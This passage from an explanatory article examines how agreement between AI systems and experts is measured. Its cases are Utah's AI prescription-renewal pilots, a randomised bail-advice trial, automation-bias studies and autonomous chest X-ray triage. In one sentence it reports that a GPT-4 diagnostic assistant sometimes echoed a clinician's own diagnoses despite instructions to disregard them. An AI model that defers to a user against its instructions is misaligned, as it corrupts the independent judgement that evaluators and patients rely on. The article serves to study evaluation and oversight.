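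In the 9% of renewal cases where physicians disagreed with the AI, they mostly wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, rather than to refuse outright, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

We can combine these percentages into a table for 100 typical cases if we assume that a physician who called an escalation too cautious would have renewed the prescription.

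| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalates | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The AI and the first physician agreed in about 85% of all cases, with a kappa of 0.61. The AI was more often too cautious than too willing to renew, which the state called "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

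A less reassuring figure in the table is that the AI recommended renewing a quarter of the prescriptions physicians would have held back (6.5 of about 26, out of 100 prescriptions in total). The 91% does not reflect this because it is a share of the renewals the AI recommended, not of the prescriptions physicians would have held back. Some of the physicians' reasons for waiting may have been minor, so the quarter measures disagreement, not harm.

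Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's first threshold, so two companies in the same state programme can face very different tests for the same kind of independence. These figures don't show that Doctronic's AI is worse than Legion's, because the two handle different drugs and different physicians review them.

Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations were too cautious. This could help patients, but it would also change the system the physicians tested. The added approvals would come from cases the old version would have escalated, where mistakes are probably more common. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned about vendors making significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at first. A tuned system should have to requalify, at least on the kinds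 of cases it newly approves.

### Why re-reviewing only the disagreements raises the rate

The rise from 91% to 97% came from asking for a second opinion only when the first physician had not endorsed the AI's recommendation. If the first physician endorses a share $p$ of the renewals and the second endorses a share $r$ of the rest, the reported rate becomes

$$p + (1-p)\,r$$

This can never be lower than $p$. In Doctronic's case, 0.91 + 0.09 × $r$ = 0.97, so the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals the first had endorsed, and had rejected one in 15, the six-percentage-point gain would have disappeared.

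The effect can be large even if both physicians are equally strict. Suppose that each of two physicians would endorse 91% of the AI's renewals, and that their objections are unrelated. Then 99% of the renewals would have at least one physician's endorsement, but only 83% would have both. A company could report any of the three figures as "agreement with physicians".

Second opinions are still useful. Second physicians did not agree with two-thirds of the first physicians' objections, so not all of those objections should count as AI mistakes. The remedy is to send a random sample of the endorsed renewals to a second physician too, as the Cedars-Sinai researchers did with visits in which the AI and the physician had agreed. The second physician should not know which group a case comes from.

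If Nolla's first stage works as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes, it avoids the problem because two independent physicians have to approve every prescription. The state would still have to decide how to count cases in which only one physician agrees with the AI. It should decide before seeing the results, since the choice could easily move the rate across the 95% threshold.

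### Would a physician pass the same test?

Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that clinicians were agreeing with Doctronic's AI "as often as they agree with each other". Agreement between clinicians is the right baseline, but the slides give neither rate, and the rate between clinicians can't be calculated from the published results. That would require two physicians to judge the same ordinary cases, but the second physician saw only cases that were already in dispute.

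Equal disagreement rates can also involve unequal harm. Suppose two physicians disagree on nine renewals in 100, always over whether a routine blood test can wait another month. An AI might also disagree with them on nine, but one of these might be a blood thinner for a patient who has reported bleeding. The state could check for this by grading disagreements between physicians on the same risk scale it uses for their disagreements with the AI.

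The comparison also raises a problem for high thresholds. If an AI made no mistakes but the physician reviewing it was wrong in 2% of cases, the two would disagree in 2% of cases. The AI would then pass Legion's first stage only 44% of the time and would almost never pass the second. If physicians agreed with each other in only 91% of cases, a physician in the AI's place would have almost no chance of passing even the first stage.

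An AI could still reach 98% agreement because physicians may agree far more often on simple renewals than on medicine in general. A patient who has taken the same antidepressant for years without trouble gives them little to disagree about. Reviewers may also be answering an easier question, since Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate, and a physician can accept a renewal as appropriate even if they would have handled it differently. Reviewers may also defer to a recommendation they have already seen.

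An agreement threshold that physicians could not reach on all cases can still usefully limit the AI's scope. To meet it, a company would have to restrict the AI to cases so clear that almost any physician would decide them the same way, and escalate everything else. Those are good cases to hand over first. But the agreement rate then has to be reported with the share of cases the AI escalated, because an AI that escalates 80% of its requests can reach 98% agreement on the rest and still be of little use.

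### Flecainide, apixaban and folic acid in one sample

Doctronic's original list had 192 drugs. It included folic acid, a vitamin, alongside apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat but can cause a dangerous one. If the first 250 patients had been spread evenly across the list, each drug would have had about 1.3 patients.

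Patients request some drugs more often than others, so many drugs might not have appeared at all. If 2% of the patients asked for apixaban, physicians would have reviewed five such requests. Even if they found no disagreement in those five, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 45%.

A single agreement rate also gives every drug the same weight. Suppose 240 of 250 requests are for low-risk drugs such as folic acid, and the other ten are for riskier drugs such as apixaban, which get a stakes weight of 50. Physicians review every request, so all the sampling weights are 1.

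| Where the four disagreements fall | Plain agreement | Risk-weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All on low-risk drugs | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| All on high-risk drugs | 98.4% | 73.0% |

Both results would pass a 98% threshold, although in the second one the AI and the physician disagreed on 40% of the high-risk requests.

State officials came to recognise that some drugs on the list needed different treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, responded to concerns from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. It proposed removing flecainide and adding safeguards for several other drugs:

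- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the AI should ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill. Any "yes" should go to a physician. Patients should also see a physician at about 90 days, and have current laboratory results on file before they get the drug.
- For steroids such as prednisone, the AI should not renew short courses on its own. Long-term users should see a physician at 60 days and every quarter after that.
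- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the patient should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a physician at 90 days.

According to the memorandum, Doctronic's list also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the new requirement for laboratory results before a patient can renew apixaban. The discrepancy suggests that the original selection, which several clinical experts had reviewed, did not separate the drugs by risk well enough.

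The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. Its new rule of 250 prescriptions per group is a clear improvement on 250 patients overall. If physicians disagreed with none of the 250, the upper bound on the disagreement rate in that group would be 1.2%.

How much this helps depends on how the drugs are grouped. The original contract sorted them into nine classes, mostly by the condition or part of the body they treat. Flecainide was in a class with about 40 other heart and circulation drugs, including common pills for cholesterol, and apixaban was in a class with aspirin. These classes are convenient for a pharmacist, but they don't group drugs by risk. Apixaban, rivaroxaban and other drugs that can cause severe bleeding should have their own risk bucket. The state would need about 3,000 reviews with no disagreements to rule out a disagreement rate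 above one in 1,000 in that bucket.

August AI's list comes closer to this because it has tiers based on risk. Its AI will begin with the safer drugs, so early mistakes should do less harm. Good results there would be evidence that its identity checks and record searches work, which matter for every drug. They would be weak evidence that the AI recognises the warning signs of bleeding in a patient on apixaban, so each tier needs its own agreement rate.

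### The physicians' objections and the state's replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of side effects, interactions, the dose and whether the drug still works, and that without one, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

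The American College of Physicians raised a similar concern in a letter to the board. It argued that renewals are often more complex than they look, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. It objected to any AI approving renewals without a physician reviewing the decision at the time.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day, said that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The AI also had to ask about the matters the board had listed, and patients had to see a clinician at regular intervals. If the AI and the physician disagreed, other reviewers analysed the case and scored its risk.

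This is a good answer for the first stage, but it does not settle the objection to the later stages, in which the AI sends renewals before anyone has checked them. The case for those stages rests largely on the agreement rate, which cannot show whether the AI's assessment is as thorough as the board wants. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not find out that a patient's kidneys were failing, the physician might not know either, and both would approve the drug.

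The state's own memorandum lists what pharmacy records can lack, including recent kidney tests, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder and a pregnancy. It also says that missing information matters most in chronic disease care, which is what Doctronic's AI handles.

Its main defence is that ordinary practice is often no better. Physicians who cover for a colleague may approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah also allows pharmacists to give an emergency refill without a physician's authorisation. Refusing or delaying a renewal can also do harm, because patients who stop taking their drugs get sicker, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The memorandum therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full medical records or accept a free video visit.

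That is a reasonable argument for letting the pilot continue, but it weakens the agreement rate as evidence of safety. If physicians usually renew prescriptions with little review, an AI can match their decisions without being careful. The reviewers in the pilot may be more careful than that, since they know the state is watching. They also work for Doctronic, whose AI gains independence when they agree with it. The state has started an independent review of the data, and a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the prescription reviews in Nolla's pilot.

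The risk scores are the part of the state's reply closest to a risk-weighted measure. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that Doctronic had used a published framework to grade the risk of the disagreements. All were rated "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk", and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is much more informative than a count of disagreements and is some evidence against the worst fears about the pilot.

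However, Doctronic supplied the grades, and the update does not include the number of cases in each category, so readers cannot calculate a weighted rate. Mistakes that the AI and the physician shared received no grade. A small sample may also have contained few requests for the most dangerous drugs, in which case mild grades would partly reflect which drugs patients requested.

Rare mistakes will be harder to find once physicians review only 5–10% of renewals. Suppose Doctronic's AI handles 1,000 renewals in a month and makes five dangerous mistakes. A random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time, and a 5% sample about 77% of the time. If the mistakes all involve blood thinners, and those account for 50 of the renewals, physicians could review all 50 and a random 50 of the other 950. They would catch all five mistakes in their sample with the same 100 reviews as a 10% sample.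 Each of the 50 randomly chosen cases would need a sampling weight of 19 in the overall agreement rate, because it represents 19 renewals.

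## Bail hearings: whether the expert agreed with the advice or followed it

Physicians in Utah's prescription pilots review renewals that the AI has already recommended. A physician who agrees may have judged the case independently and reached the same answer, or may have had doubts and accepted the recommendation anyway. The agreement rate counts both as matches. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to know what the expert would have decided without the advice.

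Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured whether a judge followed advice on bail or would have made the same decisions without it. They gave the judge a computer-generated recommendation in randomly chosen hearings and withheld it in the rest. The recommendation came from a simple risk score, but the same experiment would work with a modern AI assistant.

### A recommendation in half of the hearings

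Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a judge sets the terms on which the person can leave jail before trial. A *signature bond* requires no payment, while *cash bail* requires the person to deposit a set sum with the court before release. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

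Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial:

| | Advice withheld | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
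| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without seeing its recommendation, which measures independent agreement. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the recommendation never led the judge away from the PSA's answer, it removed nearly a fifth of the disagreements (5.6 of 30.1 points).

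The advice changed who got cash bail but had little effect on how often the judge set it overall. The judge set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the advice and 25.6% with it. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the advice and 52% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge's use of cash bail fell from 15% without the advice to 11% with it.

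### Outcomes that nobody sees

To find out whether the advice improved the judge's decisions, researchers need to know which decisions were wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues define a wrong decision by what the person would do if released on a signature bond. A decision is a false reassurance if the judge grants a signature bond and the police later arrest the person for a new crime. A decision is a false alarm if the judge demands cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime if released on a signature bond.

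Court records eventually reveal the false reassurances but not the false alarms, because nobody learns what a person in jail would have done if released. Some people pay the bail and leave, but having money at stake may change how they behave, so their outcomes don't show what they would have done if released without bail. Statisticians call it the *selective labels problem* when a decision determines which outcomes can be seen. Doctors have the same problem when they send a patient to hospital as a precaution, since nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered at home.

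Leaving out the people with cash bail would not solve the problem. A good judge sets cash bail for the people most likely to reoffend, so the ones who get signature bonds are safer than average. A score that failed to identify dangerous people might look harmless in that group.

### Why showing advice at random allows a comparison

Random assignment helps because it makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond is about the same in both.

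Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge decides 1,000 cases without advice and 1,000 with it:

| | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 560 | 550 |
| Signature bond, new arrest (false reassurance) | 190 | 170 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 280 |
| False alarms if 600 would stay out of trouble | 40 | 50 |
| False alarms if 750 would stay out of trouble | 190 | 200 |

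The first three rows are visible in court records. The last two depend on how many of the 1,000 people would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, which nobody knows. If the number is 600, the judge alone correctly released 560 of them and must have demanded cash bail from the other 40. The judge with advice released 550 and demanded cash bail from 50. If the number is 750, there are 190 false alarms without advice and 200 with it. The advice adds ten false alarms in either case, because the unknown number cancels out when one count is subtracted from the other.

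In symbols, let $g$ be the share of cases with a signature bond and no new arrest, $r$ the share of false reassurances and $f$ the share of false alarms, with subscript 0 for the judge alone and 1 for the judge with advice. Since $g + f$ is the share of people who would stay out of trouble,

$$g_0 + f_0 = g_1 + f_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_1 - f_0 = g_0 - g_1$$

The two errors can also carry different costs. If a false alarm is $\ell$ times as bad as a false reassurance, the advice changes the total cost of errors by

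$$(r_1 - r_0) + \ell\,(g_0 - g_1)$$

Researchers can observe every term except $\ell$, which is a value judgment. In the invented example, the change is −20 + 10$\ell$ per 1,000 cases. The advice helps if unnecessary cash bail is less than twice as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest, and does harm if it is more than twice as bad.

The judge's error rate remains unknown, with or without advice. In the example, the number of people who would stay out of trouble could be anywhere from 560 to 810, so the judge alone could be wrong in 19% to 44% of cases. The experiment can show that advice made a judge better or worse, but it cannot show that the judge is good enough with or without advice.

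The calculation also relies on two assumptions that randomisation does not guarantee. The first is that the advice affects what people do after the hearing only through the judge's decision. This would be false if, for example, an arrested person behaved differently because they heard about a high risk score, which might happen. The second is that advice in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others, which is why Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests. Such effects between cases could be a serious problem in a long AI pilot, because an expert who sees an assistant's suggestions every day will learn what it usually recommends and may start to decide the same way when the suggestion is hidden. The difference between the two groups would then understate the assistant's influence.

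### Judge alone, judge with advice and score alone

The advice changed the judge's decisions without making them detectably better. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in false reassurances, false alarms or the two combined. They also found no sign that the judge was especially good at overriding the PSA when it was wrong.

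These were interim data, from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The final results are similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) covers hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But the share of all cases with new criminal activity was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

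The trial never let the PSA decide alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could partly estimate how well it would have done. If the judge granted a signature bond, court records show whether the person was arrested again, so researchers can score both the judge's decision and the PSA's. If the judge and the PSA both chose cash bail, they were both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. The difficulty arises when the judge demanded cash bail but the PSA would have granted a signature bond, as in 89 of the 943 cases without advice. Researchers can assume first that all of these people would have been arrested again and then that none would have, which gives a range for the difference between the judge and the PSA. The other half of the trial narrows this range because the judge released some similar people there.

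The PSA alone would have produced substantially more false alarms than the judge. The difference in false reassurances was not statistically significant. Which of the two is better overall depends on the relative cost of a false alarm:

| Outcome that bail is meant to prevent | Judge alone is better if a false alarm is at least this many times as bad as a false reassurance |
|---|---|
| New crime | 1.78 |
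| Missed court date | 1.63 |
| New violent crime | 0.35 |

For violent crime, the judge did better even if both errors count equally. For new crime of any kind, weighting the errors equally gives no clear answer. At ratios below those in the table the data are ambiguous, and no ratio from 0.01 to 100 favoured the PSA. The paper's abstract states without qualification that replacing the judge with the PSA gives worse results. That is a fair summary for someone who thinks unnecessary bail is the worse error. But for someone who considers a new crime ten times as bad as unnecessary bail, the ratio is 0.1, and the trial does not show whether the judge or the PSA did better.

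The method can also test a system that took no part in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 the facts that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge and produced more false alarms. Llama 3 is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models. However, an organisation could use the same records to test a new model without another trial.

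They also looked for cases in which the judge should see or follow the PSA's advice. The only ones they found involved people who had fairly high scores for both new crime and missed court dates, as well as a warning flag for violence. Showing the advice in only those cases would have lowered the judge's error rate by about one percentage point.

A deeper problem is that the paper counts cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would reoffend on a signature bond, even if they would also reoffend on cash bail. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail deters only about 5% of arrested people and doesn't change how the other 95% behave. If so, many "correct" cash bail decisions did not prevent any reoffending. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that a definition using both outcomes would require stronger assumptions. Griffin and colleagues cite bail's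 weak effect and the PSA's poor ability to tell risky people from safe ones as likely reasons the trial found no benefit.

### Experiments that planted wrong advice

The bail trial measured how much the advice influenced the judge on average, but it could not show how often the judge followed advice that was clearly wrong. Medical researchers have tested this by planting errors in advice.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

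| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the study compares correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and radiologists might respond differently to a product that rarely makes mistakes.

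These results would make an agreement rate very misleading. The AI's suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 mammograms. If every wrong rating on a wrongly labelled mammogram repeated the suggestion, the inexperienced radiologists would have agreed with the AI in about 80% of cases and the very experienced ones in 74%. The agreement rate would have been higher with the weaker reviewers, and above the AI's actual accuracy with both groups.

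In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. With only 30 readings per group, this doesn't prove that experts are immune to the AI's errors, and the mammography results suggest that they aren't.

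Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from bad advice. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

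| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Those averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the cases with bad advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the advice, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

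In the trial, trained physicians who were free to ignore ChatGPT's advice often failed to catch its mistakes. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would be better off without ChatGPT. An organisation that counts on expert review to catch an AI's errors should test whether its own experts catch them.

### Deciding before, after or at random

An evaluator can arrange the review in three main ways, and the agreement rate means something different in each.

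| Review design | What the agreement rate measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded: the expert decides without seeing the advice | How often the AI and the expert reach the same answer independently | How the expert would respond to the advice in daily work |
| Unblinded: the expert decides after seeing the advice | How often the AI's suggestion survives review | How much of the agreement is deference |
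| Randomised: the expert sees the advice in some cases, chosen at random | Independent agreement in one group and agreement in use in the other | Which individual decisions the advice changed |

The difference can be large enough to decide whether an AI passes a test. Suppose physicians would independently disagree with an AI in 10% of cases but drop 85% of those objections after seeing its recommendation. The agreement rate would be 90% in a blinded review but 90% + 0.85 × 10% = 98.5% in an unblinded one, enough to meet the 98% threshold in one of Utah's pilots.

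A randomised review would reveal the 8.5-point gap, but it needs many cases. The bail trial had nearly 950 in each group and could measure the effect of the advice to within about four percentage points. With 100 high-stakes cases in each group and similar agreement rates, the margin of error would be about 12 points. The advice may also have more influence in some risk buckets than in others, so a precise figure for routine cases would be weak evidence about dangerous ones.

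An easier option is to record two decisions, one before the expert sees the advice and one after. The first gives the blinded agreement rate, and the second shows which cases the advice changed. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (*Under what influence*, 2026) argue that the final agreement rate and the number of changed decisions are not enough without knowing whether the changes were improvements. In four medical studies with 330 clinicians, they found agreement of up to 81% but large differences in how much the AI affected decision quality.

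The number of times experts change their minds after seeing an AI's advice doesn't by itself show whether the advice corrected a mistake or the experts simply deferred to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their ratings. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had missed as that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI.

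Agreement can also arise because the AI follows the expert. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group entered their own answers along with the case before the AI gave its opinion. In a sample of 58 cases that the researchers later checked, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. The AI sometimes followed the clinician despite instructions to disregard their answers. An evaluator who lets the expert decide first must therefore also keep the expert's notes out of the AI's input, or the agreement rate will include cases where the AI followed the expert.

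### The case for showing experts the advice

Blinded review is the better test of independent agreement, but doctors may never work that way in practice. If a hospital plans to have a doctor check every suggestion, patients will receive whatever the doctor decides after reading it. Unblinded review measures those decisions, including the effect of errors the doctor catches and errors the AI introduces.

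Advice can also improve those decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 75% with ordinary references such as medical websites. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, but the difference between those two scores was not statistically significant. Among clinicians who answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A blinded review would have counted many of those 52 initial answers as disagreements, even though the clinicians improved them after reading the AI's reasoning.

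Blinded review also takes more work. An expert who decides each case without the assistant's suggestion loses the time the assistant was supposed to save, and may need to look at the case again after seeing it. In a busy clinic, that could delay treatment.

These are good reasons to use unblinded review for an assistant that will keep working under a doctor's supervision. They are much weaker when the organisation is deciding whether to remove the doctor. Nobody will then catch the errors the doctor used to catch, and the agreement rate may already count errors the doctor accepted as agreement. For that decision, the organisation needs blinded review of at least a random sample from each risk bucket, with adjudication when the AI and the expert differ.

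An organisation that keeps the doctor can test the review by planting errors, as Qazi and colleagues did. It should use past or invented cases so that no patient receives the wrong treatment, and concentrate on errors that would do serious harm. The test needs to include enough errors, because reviewers who catch all of 20 planted errors could still be missing up to 14% of such errors in general.

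## Chest X-rays: equal miss rates with unequal consequences

Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong, but a radiologist still has to read and report each one. Some developers and hospitals propose leaving the normal ones to an AI. The AI scores how likely each image is to contain an abnormality. If the score falls below a cut-off, the AI reports the chest as normal and no radiologist looks at the image. All other images go to a radiologist.

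No information outside the image identifies an X-ray as normal, so the AI has to judge from the image whether it belongs in the low-risk bucket. If the AI overlooks a tumour, it may put that image in the low-risk bucket, which nobody reads. Once the system is running, experts no longer judge the cleared images, so the evidence for comparing their decisions with the AI's has to come from studies in which radiologists read every image.

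### Where to set the cut-off

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial system on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Two chest radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's output, and a third settled their disagreements. The radiologists judged 429 images normal and 1,100 abnormal, including 617 critical ones.

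The system cleared 130 images, of which 120 were normal. Those 120 were 28% of the normal images but 7.8% of all images. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), nine of the ten abnormal images showed only trivial findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth showed a faint pneumonia, which the hospital's report had also missed.

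The system caught 99.1% of the abnormal images and 99.8% of the critical ones, while the hospitals' reports caught 72.3% and 93.5%. For a patient whose X-ray the system has cleared, however, the relevant figure is the share of cleared images that were critical, which was one in 130. The system cleared so few images that the upper bound on this share is as high as about 3.6%.

*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), from the same group, then tested several cut-offs on images from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists again set the standard without seeing the AI's output. This time they counted an image as normal if it showed only minor findings from a predefined list, which gave 730 normal and 1,231 abnormal images. The number of misses at each cut-off can be calculated from the detection counts that ConsultantLive reports.

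| Share of abnormal images caught | Normal images cleared | Abnormal images missed | Abnormal share of cleared images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 24 | 5.9% |

Loosening the cut-off from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more normal images and misses 11 more abnormal ones, or 15 normal images cleared per additional miss. Loosening it further to 98.0% clears only 41 more normal images and misses 12 more abnormal ones, or fewer than four cleared per additional miss.

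Whether either step is worthwhile depends on what the system misses. At the strictest setting, it missed one abnormal image, which showed a faint rib fracture that a radiologist graded as critical. The 12 extra misses at the loosest setting included a tumour that the hospital's radiologist had spotted and referred for a CT scan.

The last column of the table also depends on how common abnormal images are. Nearly two-thirds of the Danish images were abnormal. If only 5% had been, the abnormal share of cleared images at the 99.0% setting would have been about 0.1%, even though the system would have been no better at finding disease. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency department where an AI was right 99.7% of the time when it found no collapsed lung. Only four of the 346 X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and the AI missed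 one of them.

### Two readers who each miss 2%

Suppose two AI readers examine the same 5,000 X-rays. Of these, 4,000 are normal, 900 show only old scars and 100 show a tumour. Each reader misses 20 of the 1,000 abnormal images, or 2%, and neither raises a false alarm. Reader A misses only scars, and Reader B misses only tumours.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Scars missed | 20 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
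| Tumours missed | 0 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Abnormal images caught | 98% | 98% |
| Plain agreement | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Risk-weighted agreement | 99.9% | 86.6% |

Readers A and B score the same on plain agreement and on kappa. In the last row, a missed tumour has a stakes weight of 100 and any other mistake has a weight of 1, so the largest possible sum is 100 × 100 + 900 + 4,000 = 14,900. Reader A's misses add up to 20 and Reader B's to 2,000.

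This works only if the weights come from someone who knows what each image shows. If an evaluator weighted the images by the category the AI assigned, every missed tumour would get the weight of a normal X-ray, and the two readers would tie again.

### 158 misses by the AI and 158 by radiologists

The Danish group made the same comparison with real images. The hospitals' reports had missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays, so the researchers loosened the AI's cut-off until it missed 158 too. A chest radiologist then graded every miss. The radiologist could see the patient's earlier X-rays but did not know whether the AI or the report had missed the finding.

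According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a miss was critical if the radiologist would have called the referring doctor immediately, checked whether someone had already acted on the finding, or explicitly asked for follow-up imaging. It was clinically significant if the radiologist would have expected some action, and insignificant if the finding belonged in the report but required no action.

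| Grade of the missed finding | AI | Hospital reports | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 | 0.01 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 | 0.46 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 | 0.11 |
| Total | 158 | 158 | |

The AI's misses were more serious. It missed almost twice as many critical findings, a difference that would rarely arise by chance alone, although the differences in the other two grades easily could.

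The ranking doesn't depend on the exact stakes weights. The AI had more critical misses and more misses that were clinically significant or worse (78 against 58), so its total is higher under any weights that increase with severity. With the NOHARM benchmark's weights of 1, 8 and 24, the AI's misses add up to 1,136 and the reports' to 788.

Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks the likely reason is that radiologists interpret an image using the patient's symptoms and history, which the AI did not have. Radiologists may also leave trivial findings out of a report on purpose. The study would count these as misses, which would make the radiologists' misses look milder and give the AI a looser cut-off in the comparison. The 2023 results fit this explanation, since the hospitals' reports included a far larger share of the critical abnormalities than of abnormalities in general.

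No one proposes to let an AI work alone at such a loose cut-off. The AI missed no more critical findings than the radiologists' reports once it caught at least 95.4% of abnormal images. At that setting, it would miss about 57 abnormal images, roughly a third of the 158 that the reports missed. A hospital that set the cut-off to match its radiologists' overall miss rate would have nearly doubled the critical misses among these patients.

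One radiologist assigned these grades by judging how urgently someone should have acted, and the study did not track what happened to the patients. The researchers used old images, and they call for a live test before hospitals adopt the method widely.

### Half a million screening X-rays in Moscow

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, run in Moscow from May to September 2024. Three AI products, set to catch as many abnormalities as possible, processed 575,549 screening images. They classed 54.8% as normal, and the researchers report clinically significant errors in 0.05% of cases.

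That percentage includes the images that the AI passed on to a radiologist. Among the 315,491 images the AI classed as normal, experts found 290 clinically significant misses, or 0.09%, which is still low.

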